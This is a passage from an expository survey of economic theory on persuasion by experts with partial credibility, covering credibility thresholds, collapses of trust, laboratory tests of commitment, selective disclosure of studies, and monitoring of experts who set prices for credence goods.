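$$v^*_\chi(\mu_0)=\max_{\beta,\gamma,k}\;\Big\{k\,\hat v_\gamma(\beta)+(1-k)\,\bar v(\gamma)\Big\},$$

where $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $k$ must satisfy the averaging condition and the credibility constraint.

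These steps show that the expert cannot earn more than $v^*_\chi(\mu_0)$. Lipnowski and colleagues construct an equilibrium that achieves this payoff by combining the best cheap-talk equilibrium for a client whose prior is $\gamma$ with the best binding rule for a client whose prior is $\beta$.

The formula reproduces both extremes. At $\chi=0$, the credibility constraint makes every message a top message, so $k=0$, $\gamma=\mu_0$ and the payoff is $\bar v(\mu_0)$. At $\chi=1$, the constraint does not bind. The expert can choose $\gamma$ so that the cap equals the maximum of $v$ and cuts off nothing, then put all the weight on the other messages. The payoff is then the ordinary concave envelope.

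In a shortcut from an early draft by Lipnowski and colleagues, the expert makes $k$ as large as the credibility constraint allows for any given $\gamma$. Shifting weight from the top messages to the others cannot hurt the expert, because top messages must all give the same payoff, whereas the others only have to stay below the cap.

### Solving the central bank example

To earn more than 1, the leader needs a top message that persuades the firm to make a large investment, so the firm's belief $\gamma$ after that message must be at least 3/4. A higher belief would use up good states without increasing the investment, so $\gamma=3/4$ is best. Let $p=1-k$ be the probability of a top message.

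The state is bad for a quarter of top messages, so the credibility constraint for the bad state is $p/4\ge(1-\chi)/2$, where $p$ is the probability of a top message. This requires $p$ to be at least $2(1-\chi)$. The state is good for the other three-quarters, and good states have a total probability of 1/2, so $p$ can be at most 2/3. Both conditions can hold only if $\chi$ is at least 2/3. If $\chi$ is lower, the leader cannot get a large investment and earns 1.

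The best binding rule has $p=1/2$, which satisfies the credibility constraint as long as $\chi$ is at least 3/4. In that range the leader still earns the full commitment value of 3/2.

When credibility is between 2/3 and 3/4, the leader's interference makes the top message too common in bad states. To keep the firm's belief at 3/4, the bank must match each extra bad state reported as good with three more good states. These have to come from the message that leads to a small investment, which must cover one good state for every three bad ones. For each good state the bank takes from that message, it must also remove three bad states, and in those it has to tell the firm that the economy is bad.

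The leader's payoff follows from the same accounting. Top messages earn $2p$. They leave good states with a total probability of $\tfrac12-\tfrac34p$, which can support small investments with four times that probability, or $2-3p$. The total is $2-p$, so the leader chooses the smallest permitted $p$, which is $2(1-\chi)$, and earns $2\chi$:

$$v^*_\chi=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \chi<\tfrac23,\\[2pt] 2\chi & \text{if } \tfrac23\le\chi\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \tfrac32 & \text{if } \chi>\tfrac34.\end{cases}$$

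| Credibility | Chance of large investment | Chance of small investment | Chance of none | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Below 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At $\chi=0.7$, for example, an independent bank reports "good" in six-sevenths of good states and gives a middling report in the rest. In bad states, it gives the middling report three-sevenths of the time and otherwise reports "bad".

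A large investment actually becomes more likely as credibility falls from 3/4 to 2/3. The leader would prefer fewer large investments and more small ones, but cannot stop the "good" report from going out whenever the bank gives in. (The firm does better at 2/3 than under full credibility.)

### Why more credibility never lowers the best payoff

An expert with more credibility can always reproduce what an expert with less credibility does. Take an equilibrium at credibility $\chi'$, with an announced rule $\pi'$ and a free expert who follows the strategy $\sigma$. At a higher credibility $\chi$, let the expert announce a mixture of the two:

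$$\pi=\frac{\chi'}{\chi}\,\pi'+\Big(1-\frac{\chi'}{\chi}\Big)\sigma.$$

If a free expert still follows $\sigma$, the client receives messages according to

$$\chi\pi+(1-\chi)\sigma=\chi'\pi'+(\chi-\chi')\sigma+(1-\chi)\sigma=\chi'\pi'+(1-\chi')\sigma,$$

just as before. The client therefore forms the same beliefs after each message and responds in the same way. A free expert faces the same responses as before, so $\sigma$ is still optimal. Every equilibrium outcome at $\chi'$ is also an equilibrium outcome at $\chi$, and so the best one at $\chi$ is at least as good for the expert.

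In the running example, at $\chi'=2/3$, the expert announces the full truth and a free expert always says "high". To copy this at $\chi=0.8$, the expert announces a rule that is five-sixths full truth and one-sixth "always say high". The best rule at 0.8 is therefore to say "high" in every high state and in a sixth of low ones. This rule includes lies that a less credible expert would have told anyway.

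The proof does not require the expert to want the same action in every state. But it concerns the expert's expected payoff before anyone knows whether the rule binds, which is an average over bound and free experts, whose payoffs may be very different.

### Why small losses of credibility can cause sudden drops

When credibility falls just below 2/3, the expert's best payoff drops from 1/2 to 0 in the running example and from 4/3 to 1 in the central bank example. Lipnowski and colleagues call this a collapse of trust. Their Proposition 2 shows that such collapses are a general feature of models with finitely many states and actions. If commitment has any value to the expert at some prior, then there is a prior that gives every state a positive probability and at which the best payoff drops suddenly as credibility falls past some level.

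The only exception is when the expert and the client have no conflict, meaning that in every state, a client who knew the state would give the expert the highest payoff the expert could get under any belief. The expert can then just tell the truth and gains nothing from commitment.

At a prior where the cheap-talk value is lowest, the expert can earn more than that value only if the highest-payoff messages do. As credibility falls, an expert who is free to ignore the announced rule sends these messages more often in the wrong states, which makes them less convincing. At first, the expert can offset this by announcing a more informative rule. Eventually even the most informative rule is only just enough, and any further loss of credibility makes the messages unconvincing, so the expert's payoff drops.

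At that point, the client still receives the top messages with positive probability, and they still earn the expert strictly more than cheap talk would. The expert loses all of this extra payoff at once. Persuading the client less often cannot prevent this sudden loss, because a free expert will send any persuasive message at every opportunity.

With a finite number of actions, the client's response jumps at certain beliefs, and the sudden drops depend on this. Suppose instead that the client in the running example can choose any amount between 0 and 1 and does best by choosing an amount equal to its belief, and that the expert earns the square of that amount. The expert still wants a larger amount in every state. The best rule is the full truth at every level of credibility. The client's belief after "high" is $1/(4-3\chi)$, and "high" arrives with probability $(4-3\chi)/4$, so the expert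 earns

$$\frac{4-3\chi}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{(4-3\chi)^2}=\frac{1}{4(4-3\chi)}.$$

The expert's payoff rises smoothly from 1/16 at $\chi=0$ to 1/8 at $\chi=2/3$ and 1/4 at $\chi=1$. A regulator deciding whether to pay for a little more credibility should therefore ask whether clients make a yes-or-no decision or choose from a continuous range.

### Why drops are rare at full credibility

Most research on persuasion assumes that the rule always binds. If the expert's payoff usually collapsed as soon as credibility fell below 1, this research would be of little use for understanding real institutions, since none is perfectly credible.

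An example in the early draft by Lipnowski and colleagues shows that a small loss of credibility can sharply lower the leader's payoff. The firm has a further option, a very large investment, which earns the leader 10 but which the firm will choose only if it is certain that the economy is good. With full credibility, the leader has the bank reveal the state and earns 5 on average. With any lower credibility, the firm can never be certain, because if a message led to a very large investment, the leader would also send it in bad states. In terms of the theorem, $\gamma$ must give the bad state positive probability, so $\bar v(\gamma)$ is at most 2 and the cap rules out the payoff of 10. The leader's payoff therefore falls from 5 to 3/2 as soon as $\chi$ is below 1.

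By Proposition 3, the expert keeps the commitment value after a small enough loss of credibility, at every prior that gives each state positive probability, if and only if the client gives the expert "the benefit of the doubt". This means that each state has positive probability under at least one belief at which the expert gets the highest possible payoff. In the running example, the client acts at a belief of 1/2, which gives both states positive probability, and the expert keeps the commitment value until credibility falls to 2/3.

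This condition fails only in knife-edge cases. The firm insists on certainty only if a very large investment is no better for it than a large one, even when it knows the economy is good. If the very large one were slightly better, the firm would choose it despite a small amount of doubt. Lipnowski and colleagues show that the commitment value is robust for almost every specification of the two parties' preferences.

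The proposition rules out a drop in the leader's payoff at a credibility of 1 but not just below 1, so it offers only limited reassurance. If the firm made the very large investment at any belief of at least 0.99, the condition would hold, but the leader's payoff would still fall from about 5 to 3/2 when credibility dropped below roughly 0.99. For a particular institution, the location of the threshold matters, and it can be calculated from the theorem.

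### Experts whose wishes depend on the state

Theorem 1 assumes that the expert cares only about the client's action. For cheap talk with two states, *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that the quasiconcave envelope still gives the highest payoff the expert can robustly obtain when the expert's preferences also depend slightly on the state.

Min drops the assumption in *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*. The expert's expected payoff still never falls as credibility rises, as the copying argument implies. Min also finds that in a standard version of Crawford and Sobel's setting, both the expert and the client can be strictly better off with partial credibility than with cheap talk, and better off again with full commitment, however much their interests conflict.

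In this version, the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The client wants its action to match the state, the expert wants an action that is higher by a fixed amount $b$, and each loses the square of the distance from their ideal. The client's action equals the expected state given what it knows, so its errors average to zero. The expert's expected loss is therefore the client's expected loss plus $b^2$. The expert can't change $b^2$ by talking, so before learning the state, the expert wants the client to be as well informed as possible. Their interests conflict only once the expert knows the state and is tempted to exaggerate.

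Partial credibility helps here even if the expert's bias is extreme. Suppose $b$ is so large that a free expert always wants the highest action available, which makes cheap talk useless, and let $\chi=1/2$. The expert can announce a rule that reports the state exactly if it is below about 0.586 and says only "high" otherwise. A free expert always says "high", so any exact report must have come from the rule, and the client can believe it. The client responds to "high" with an action of about 0.586. The client's expected loss falls from 1/12 (about 0.083) to about 0.057, and the expert's falls by the same amount.

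Under the other kind of rule Min considers, the bound expert sends pure noise. This draws on *Noisy talk* (2007), which shows that in the same setting a little noise can raise welfare for almost every level of bias. If a low report might be noise, the client reacts to it less strongly, so an expert who sees a low state has less reason to exaggerate.

### The choice of equilibrium

All of these payoffs come from the expert's best equilibrium, and others may be much worse for the expert. In the running example at $\chi=0.7$, if the client never acts, a free expert gains nothing from any message and so is willing to say "low" in high states and "high" in low ones. If the announced rule is fully truthful, the client's belief after "high" is then only 7/16, so the client is right not to act. An equilibrium of this kind exists whatever rule the expert announces, so the expert's payoff at this level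 of credibility could be 1/2 or zero.

Lipnowski and colleagues justify choosing the expert's favourite equilibrium by treating the expert as a principal who can steer the client towards it. This is plausible for an expert who can publicly bind the report, but less so for one whose promises are in doubt. They acknowledge in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that the argument may be weaker in that case, and they study what happens without the assumption.

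They find that neither the expert's best nor worst equilibrium payoff is higher under partial credibility than under full commitment. For almost all client preferences, the worst payoff also approaches the commitment value as credibility approaches 1. But the copying argument no longer settles every comparison. A more credible expert might not find it optimal to announce the copied rule, and lower credibility could eliminate some bad equilibria, because the expert then chooses freely more often and each free choice must be optimal.

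In the running example, the choice of equilibrium matters most when credibility $\chi$ is between 2/3 and 3/4. Above 3/4, the expert can announce a rule so informative that the client acts on "high" whatever a free expert does. This guarantees the expert almost $(1+\chi)/4$, which is 0.45 at $\chi=0.8$ and 0.475 at $\chi=0.9$, compared with 1/2 in the favourite equilibrium.

Fréchette and colleagues select an equilibrium differently, by assuming that an expert who is indifferent between strategies chooses the one with the highest probability of saying "high" in the high state. This rules out the perverse equilibrium at $\chi=0.7$. A free expert now says "high" in every high state, so when the announced rule is truthful, the client's belief after "high" is at least 10/19 and the client acts. The assumption makes the equilibrium outcome unique. Above the threshold, the expert earns the same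 as in the favourite equilibrium, so a mild preference for honesty can replace the ability to steer the client.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies another limit on commitment: the expert can run extra experiments in secret and choose which results to disclose. In many natural settings, the expert cannot obtain the commitment value in any equilibrium if the client is sufficiently unsure what type of expert it faces.

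To test whether people behave as the favourite equilibrium predicts, Fréchette and colleagues had students play the game for money, with a prior of 1/3, a threshold of 1/2 and credibility of 0.2, 0.8 or 1. They measured how informative the experts' messages were by the correlation between the state and the action that a rational client would take. At a credibility of 0.8, the correlation was 0.43 for the rules that experts announced and 0.02 for the messages they chose freely, much as the theory predicts.

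Experts also conveyed more information when they had greater credibility, but the difference was smaller than theory predicts. They conveyed more than predicted when credibility was low and less than predicted when it was high. Fréchette and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall at high credibility to "commitment blindness", meaning that some experts announced the kind of rule they would have chosen if it could not bind them.

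## How much the expert chooses to disclose

An expert with less credibility has to announce a more truthful rule to persuade the client as often. In the running example, the more truthful rule exactly offsets the extra tampering, so the client learns the same amount and gains nothing. But a client with more than two actions to choose from can end up better informed by a less credible expert.

### How truthful the rule has to be

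In the running example, the best rule misreports a fraction $1-\tfrac{2}{3\chi}$ of low states, as the previous section showed. The share $d$ that it reports truthfully is the remainder:

$$d=\frac{2/3}{\chi}.$$

| Credibility | Low states the rule reports truthfully | Belief after a "high" known to follow the rule | Low states in which the client hears "low" | Client's actual belief after "high" |
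|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | 20/27 | 9/16 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | all | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Below 2/3 the formula asks for a share above 1, which no rule can supply.

The same reasoning works for any prior $\mu_0$ and any belief $t$ at which the client starts to act:

$$d=\frac{1}{\chi}\cdot\frac{t-\mu_0}{t\,(1-\mu_0)}.$$

The second fraction is both the minimum credibility from the previous section and the share of low states that a fully bound expert would report truthfully. These are equal because credibility is at its minimum when the rule has to be completely truthful ($d=1$).

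The last two columns of the table don't change because only the rule produces "low", and as it applies less often, it produces "low" more often when it does apply. The client's payoff stays at 0, but the gain from a bound expert and the loss from a free one both grow. At $\chi=0.8$, a bound expert gets the client to act in every high state and a sixth of low ones, which is worth $\tfrac14-\tfrac18=\tfrac18$ to the client. A free expert gets the client to act in every state, which loses the client 1/2. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these come to 0.1 and −0.1.

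Published rules are therefore a poor guide to how much clients learn. An expert who promises the whole truth and one who openly reserves the right to misreport a third of bad cases can leave their clients equally well informed. A firm may tighten its published standards because clients have begun to suspect it of ignoring those standards.

### When the client gains

In the central bank example of Lipnowski and colleagues, the firm gains from the bank's limited credibility. At full credibility, the bank's two reports are equally likely. The firm expects a profit of 0 after the worse report and 1/2 after the better one, so it earns 1/4 on average. It could earn the same without any report by making a small investment.

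At a credibility of 2/3, the firm makes a large investment two-thirds of the time, again with an expected profit of 1/2, and otherwise invests nothing, so its average profit is 1/3.

| Credibility | Leader's payoff | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 |

When the bank's independence $\chi$ is between 2/3 and 3/4, the firm's profit is $1-\chi$. A firm that could set $\chi$ would therefore choose 2/3, the lowest level before the leader's influence collapses. Aiming for that level carries little risk for the firm, since a small mistake would at worst return its profit to 1/4, but the leader could lose much more.

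The firm gains when the bank is less credible, because a fully credible bank keeps its bad news vague. The less favourable of its two reports is just good enough to prompt a small investment, so it conceals many cases in which the economy is bad. A less credible bank has to move some of the good states from that report to the "good" one to keep the "good" one convincing. It then has to admit more often that the economy is bad, and the firm avoids a loss.

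Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust, and their Proposition 1 gives a general condition for it. Suppose the client has ruled out all but two states. A fully bound expert might be able to do as well as possible using only messages that reveal the state and messages that earn the highest payoff available with those two states. The condition is that, for some pair of states and some prior, these messages aren't enough, so the expert's best rule withholds useful information when it gives bad news. Then, barring coincidental ties in the client's preferences, there is some prior and some pair of credibility levels at which the client is strictly better off with the lower one. This is true in every equilibrium that is best for the expert.

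The vague report in the central bank example fails both parts of the test, because it doesn't reveal the state or earn the leader the maximum of 2. Any prior between 1/4 and 3/4 would give the firm a similar gain at some level of credibility.

If the client has only two actions and the expert always wants the same one, the client earns exactly what it would earn with no report, at every level of credibility. If acting on the persuasive message gave the client any gain on average, the expert could send the message in a few more bad states and the client would still act. An expert who can persuade at all therefore keeps adding bad states until that gain is zero. The expert also has no reason to keep bad news vague, because it gets the same lower payoff from any message that fails to persuade the client to act, however much the message reveals.

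Lower credibility doesn't always help a client with more actions to choose from, either. In the earlier example where the client chooses an amount equal to its belief, a bound expert never hides anything, so lower credibility only adds false reports and the client learns less.

Lipnowski and colleagues note that, with more than two states, the client can even strictly prefer the expert's best cheap-talk equilibrium to the expert's best equilibrium under full commitment. The client would then be better off without the institution that makes the expert's rule binding.

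### A laboratory test

Fréchette and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether people announce stricter rules when clients have more reason to doubt them. A ball is drawn at random from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The client earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly. The expert earns $2 if the client guesses red, whatever the ball's colour, so red is the high state.

The expert can send the message "red", the message "blue" or a blank. The expert first uses sliders to set the chance of each message for each colour, and the client sees these settings. The expert then learns the colour and can secretly change the settings for that colour. The message follows the announced settings with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the session. The 24 sessions involved 384 New York University undergraduates. Each played 25 rounds in the same role, expert or client, with a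 new random partner every round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, when the players had some experience.

In half the sessions, the messages were verifiable. The expert could say "red" only about a red ball and "blue" only about a blue one, but could always send a blank. As Fréchette and colleagues explain, this reverses the predicted effect of credibility, so the client should learn less when the expert has more of it. An expert with no credibility will say "red" whenever the ball is red, so the client takes a blank to mean blue and learns the colour every time. A fully credible expert can hide information by promising to send a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, and the client will then guess red on a blank. In the running example, with verifiable messages, the client would earn 1/4 if the expert had no credibility and 0 if the expert were fully credible.

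The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and a rational client's guess.

| Messages | | Credibility 0.2 | Credibility 0.8 | Credibility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be false | predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Both observed rows move in the predicted direction, upwards when messages could be false and downwards when they were verifiable.

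The disclosure formula also predicts behavior reasonably well. With a prior of 1/3, it predicts that the announced rule will report half of the blue balls truthfully at full credibility and 5/8 of them at 0.8. The rules students announced had a correlation of 0.34 at full credibility and 0.43 at 0.8, so they were stricter when the expert might be free to ignore them. Including the freely chosen messages lowers the correlation at 0.8 to 0.32, close to the 0.34 at full credibility, so the tampering roughly offset the stricter rules.

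The students in the client's role also took credibility into account. When messages could be false and the rule always applied, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often if the announced rule made red the more likely colour than if it didn't. The difference was 6 points when the rule applied only a fifth of the time.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”*, report another test of the formula, with fully credible experts and clients who were harder to persuade. The client should now guess red only when at least 3/4 sure of it, up from 1/2. Under the formula, the expert must then report 5/6 of the blue balls truthfully instead of half, and the experts shifted to more informative rules.

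The sizes of the effects, however, did not match the theory. At full credibility, theory predicts the same correlation of 0.50 whether or not messages are verifiable, but the students' correlation was 0.34 when messages could be false and 0.77 when they couldn't.

Fréchette and colleagues trace most of this gap to commitment blindness, which leads experts to disclose too little when messages can be false and too much when messages are verifiable. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the strategies that experts chose at a credibility of 0.8. When messages could be false, 46 percent of the strategies were close to the prediction, while 30 percent were to say "red" about every ball, both in the announced rule and afterwards, which tells the client almost nothing. With verifiable messages, 33 percent were to show every red ball and send a blank for every blue one, which tells the client almost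 everything.

A dislike of lying can't explain this pattern. It would make experts more informative when messages can be false, but in that case the students at high credibility were less informative than predicted. A statistical model that allows for the different kinds of expert, and for random mistakes by both sides, reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap. The experiment doesn't show why some people are blind to commitment. They may have misunderstood how the announced rule worked, or expected clients to ignore it.

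In theory, the best rule leaves the client exactly indifferent, but real people don't reliably act when they are indifferent. Given how the students playing the client responded, a fully credible expert whose messages could be false would have earned most from a rule with a correlation of about 0.60. An expert dealing with real people should therefore disclose more than the formula $(2/3)/\chi$ implies, and some of the benefit will go to the client.

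### Experts who can prove what they say

Many experts can't invent results but can withhold real ones. A drug company risks severe penalties if it forges trial data, but it may get away with not publishing a disappointing trial. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* cites a count of 4,209 trials due to report results to the American drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, of which only 40.9 percent did so within the required year.

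In the running example, an expert that knows the state and can prove it, but has no credibility, earns 1/4, half of what it would earn with commitment. It proves its case whenever the state is high, and the client takes anything less than proof to mean that the state is low.

In some settings, however, an expert can do as well with verifiable messages alone as with a binding disclosure rule. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study when this holds for an informed expert whose preferences do not depend on the state. It is possible when at least one optimal binding rule is deterministic and the expert would never do better by proving the exact state than by following that rule.

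The best rule in the running example picks a third of low states at random. But suppose that low states come in three equally likely kinds, A, B and C, all equally bad for the client. The expert can then prove the statement "the state is high or of kind A" in half of all cases. After hearing it, the client believes the state is high with probability 1/2, and so acts. In a state of kind B or C, the statement is false and the expert can't make it. The expert earns 1/2 without commitment, because the evidence now separates out a third of low states and the expert doesn't have to pick them at random.

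### Hidden studies

An expert who starts out uninformed can also create the necessary chance by commissioning imperfect studies. The expert in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* obtains the commitment value this way. That expert can hide results but not forge them, and the client sees only the disclosed results and doesn't know how many studies there were.

An expert who always wants the same thing can run the same study as many times as possible and disclose only the best result. The client knows the result is the best of several and discounts it, so each study has to be stricter than the best binding rule.

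In the running example, let each study produce "high" in every high state and in a fraction $z$ of low states. In a low state, an expert who can run $k$ studies gets no "high" result with probability $(1-z)^k$. The client acts on "high" only if this probability averages at least 2/3 over the possible values of $k$. If the expert always has one study, $z$ can be at most 1/3, as in the best binding rule. If the expert has one or two studies with equal probability, $z$ can be at most about 0.24.

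The paper's own example lets the number of studies be open-ended. After each study, the expert has to stop with probability $r$, so $k$ studies are available with probability $r(1-r)^{k-1}$. The required error rate is then

$$z=\frac{r}{r+2}.$$

The same formula holds in the running example, because in both cases the client will tolerate a false "high" in a third of low states. With $r=1/2$, the expert has two studies on average and $z$ is 1/5. If the client took a single "high" at face value, its belief would rise to 5/8, but it allows for the results it hasn't seen and ends up at 1/2. As with limited credibility, the client's suspicion forces the expert to use a stricter procedure, and the client learns the same amount overall.

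This arrangement depends on the expert always having at least one study to run. Suppose instead that it has none with probability $\nu_0$. When that happens, it has nothing to disclose, and the client cannot tell it apart from an expert who is hiding something. The paper shows that the expert still earns the commitment value only if, in every state, the best binding rule leads to the expert's least preferred outcome under that rule with probability at least $\nu_0$. The running example fails this condition for any positive $\nu_0$, because the best rule always gets the client to act in high states.

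The resulting loss is small, though. The client can act in at most a share $1-\nu_0$ of high states, and the expert's payoff falls from 1/2 to $(1-\nu_0)/2$. If the expert has no study one time in ten, it earns 0.45. An expert who can't forge a "high" result can't overuse it as a free expert does, so its payoff doesn't drop suddenly.

### Why two papers reach opposite conclusions

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the expert first runs a study whose result everyone sees, and may then be able to run further studies in private. In this setting, the expert cannot always attain the commitment value.

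Hidden studies do no harm in this model if the client knows how many studies the expert can run. An expert that can run exactly three, for example, can run three worthless ones and disclose them all to prove that it is hiding nothing. Hidden studies can cause harm only if the client is unsure of the number and the expert would like to prove more than its best rule reveals.

The paper's main example has three client actions, numbered 0, 2 and 3, and the expert earns the number of the action the client chooses. The client chooses 0 if its belief in the good state is below 1/3, 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3 if it is higher. With a prior of 1/4, the best binding rule leaves the client with a belief of 1/3 with probability 3/4 and a belief of 0 otherwise, so the expert earns 3/2 on average.

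Now let the expert have one private study with probability 1/2. Suppose that, after the public study, the client believes the state is good with probability 1/3 and would respond to silence with action 2. An expert with a private study can use it to learn the state, then prove a good state to get action 3 or stay silent about a bad one. But the client expects this, so silence lowers its belief from 1/3 to 1/5. It then chooses action 0 instead of action 2, and the expert's plan fails.

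The expert again does best by disclosing more. It can make the public study more demanding, so that a favourable result leaves the client with a belief of 4/9. If it has a private study, it runs one that moves the belief to either 2/3 or 0, and discloses only the result that raises it to 2/3. Silence now lowers the client's belief from 4/9 to exactly 1/3, still enough for action 2. The expert earns 21/16, or about 1.31, the highest equilibrium payoff according to the paper's formula for cases of this kind. The client benefits from the expert's difficulty because its belief sometimes reaches 2/3, where acting is clearly worthwhile, which it never did under the best binding rule.

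Whether this happens depends on the beliefs that the best binding rule produces. At a belief of 1/3, the expert would gain from proving that the state is good. The paper calls such a belief "non-credible", in a sense unrelated to $\chi$. In the running example, the best rule produces beliefs of 0 and 1/2. At 1/2 the client already acts, so the expert gains nothing from further proof. At 0 the state is bad, so the expert cannot prove that it is good. The expert can therefore still earn the full 1/2, however uncertain the client is about hidden studies.

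The general result applies when states and actions can be ranked so that the expert always prefers higher actions and the client finds higher actions more attractive in higher states. If the best binding rule produces only credible beliefs, the expert can earn the commitment value whatever the client thinks about the number of hidden studies. If the rule produces even one non-credible belief, then for a range of client beliefs about that number, the expert earns less than the commitment value by at least a fixed amount in every equilibrium.

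The proof compares experts with different numbers of studies. An expert with one more study can copy an expert with one fewer, learn the state from the spare study, and disclose that study only when doing so helps. If payoffs were close to the commitment value, many of these extra studies would each have to add at least a fixed amount to the payoff. With enough possible numbers of studies, the payoff would then exceed the most the client's actions can provide, which is a contradiction.

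This argument works only if the client is substantially uncertain about the number. If the client is nearly sure of it, some equilibrium comes close to the commitment value. An earlier version of *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* adds that the conclusions about the expert's average payoff are the same if the expert knows the number before designing the public study.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* would nevertheless give the expert the full 3/2 in the three-action example, provided that the expert always has at least one study. The results differ because the two papers make different assumptions about how a client responds to unexpected evidence. In the main result of *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the client may believe anything after a disclosure that never occurs in equilibrium. It may even decide that the state is bad after seeing conclusive proof that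 it is good. An expert who expects this response is no longer tempted to produce the proof. *Selective Disclosure* requires the client to rule out any state that the evidence rules out, so conclusive proof always convinces the client.

The November 2026 revision of *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* adds a version of this requirement. The expert then earns the commitment value if, whatever possibilities the evidence leaves open, the client has a reasonable response that gives the expert no more than the best binding rule would. For an expert who always wants the same thing, this condition is equivalent to the best rule producing no non-credible beliefs. Both papers therefore imply that the expert can earn the commitment value in the running example. Their results for the three-action example differ only if the client is allowed to disbelieve a proof.

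It is hard to justify concluding that a drug doesn't work after seeing proof that it does. But most real evidence is statistical, which makes suspicion easier to justify. An unexpectedly good trial may suggest that the company was able to run many trials and hid the failures. If no study could rule out any state, the added requirement would have no effect and the more optimistic result would stand. The commitment value is therefore most clearly unattainable when the expert may have conclusive proof and the client can't tell how hard the expert has looked for it.

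## Monitoring an expert who also sets the prices

When clients have better reason to trust a mechanic, the mechanic can raise prices. The models discussed so far leave this response out because they fix in advance what the expert earns from each of the client's actions. An expert who sets the prices can capture the whole benefit of monitoring, and the client can end up worse off than without monitoring.

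### Services whose need the client cannot judge

A service is a credence good if the client can't tell, even afterwards, whether it was necessary. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in 1973. Most later models add one of two safeguards. Under liability, the expert must solve the client's problem and so can't sell too little treatment. Under verifiability, the client can see which treatment the expert performed, so the expert can't charge for one and deliver another.

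Hu and Lei assume verifiability but not liability, because in their model the client makes the final choice. The client's problem is either minor or serious. A minor treatment cures only a minor problem, while a serious treatment cures both. The expert posts a price for each treatment and announces a reporting rule for its diagnoses. As before, the rule binds with probability $\chi$, here because a monitor enforces it, and the client can't tell whether it binds. The client then buys either treatment or neither. In their companion paper on cheap talk, Hu and Lei note that this freedom to choose fits car repair, financial advice and taxi rides better than medicine, where patients can often only accept or refuse what the doctor orders.

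The following numbers show how the model works.

| Problem | Probability | Client's loss if untreated | Cost of the cheapest cure | Surplus from that cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Serious | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

If every client gets the cheapest cure, the average surplus is $0.8\cdot3+0.2\cdot7=3.8$. Prices determine how the expert and the client divide it. The client's gain below is relative to going untreated.

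### Fixed prices

Suppose first that the prices are fixed at 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the serious one. The expert's margins are 3 and 4, so it would rather sell the serious treatment whatever the problem is.

A client who thinks the problem is serious with probability $q$ expects to lose $4+6q$ without treatment, so will pay 7 for the serious treatment if $q$ is at least 1/2. The minor treatment costs 4 and leaves an expected loss of $10q$, so the client buys it only when certain the problem is minor.

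If the rule always binds, the expert does best by recommending the serious treatment for every serious problem and a quarter of minor ones. The expert then recommends it to 40 percent of clients, half of whom need it. The expert earns $0.4\cdot4+0.6\cdot3=3.4$ and the client gains nothing. The remaining 0.4 of the potential surplus is wasted, because a fifth of clients receive a treatment that costs 2 more than the one they need.

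Without monitoring, the expert can make the same recommendations, but only if clients refuse the serious treatment a quarter of the time. The expert then earns 3 on average from either recommendation and has no reason to prefer one. The cheap-talk value is therefore 3.

Between these extremes, a free expert always recommends the serious treatment if the client will buy it, so the earlier threshold formula applies. With a prior of 0.2 and a client who buys at a belief of 1/2, the expert needs credibility of 0.75. At that point the expert's value jumps from 3 to 3.4. At these prices, the expert would pay up to 0.4 per client to raise credibility from just below 0.75 to 0.75, but nothing for an increase that stays below 0.75 or starts at or above it.

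### When the expert chooses the prices

An unmonitored expert can charge 4 and 6. Both treatments then have a margin of 3, so the expert has no reason to mislead the client and can tell the truth. The expert earns 3, and the client gains 4 when the problem is serious, or 0.8 on average. Together they receive the full surplus of 3.8.

The expert can't earn more than 3 by charging more than 6 for the serious treatment. If clients always accepted that recommendation, the expert would give it to everyone. Clients would then learn nothing from it and would pay at most $4+6\cdot0.2=5.2$, which leaves a margin of only 2.2. For the recommendation to stay informative at a price above 6, clients have to refuse it often enough to bring the expected margin back down to 3. Hu and Lei also find that an unmonitored expert wouldn't earn more even if it could set prices after giving advice, based on what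 each client then believed.

Monitoring lets the expert charge more than 6 without clients refusing. Suppose the expert announces a fully truthful rule and charges 4 for the minor treatment, which is the most that a client certain of having a minor problem will pay. Clients hear "serious" with probability $1-0.8\chi$, because they hear "minor" only when the problem is minor and the monitor is at work. Their belief after "serious" is therefore $0.2/(1-0.8\chi)$, and the most they will pay for the serious treatment is

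$$p_2=4+6\cdot\frac{0.2}{1-0.8\chi}=4+\frac{1.2}{1-0.8\chi}.$$

The expert charges exactly this. Its payoff is the margin on each treatment times the probability of selling it:

$$(1-0.8\chi)(p_2-3)+0.8\chi\cdot3=2.2+1.6\chi.$$

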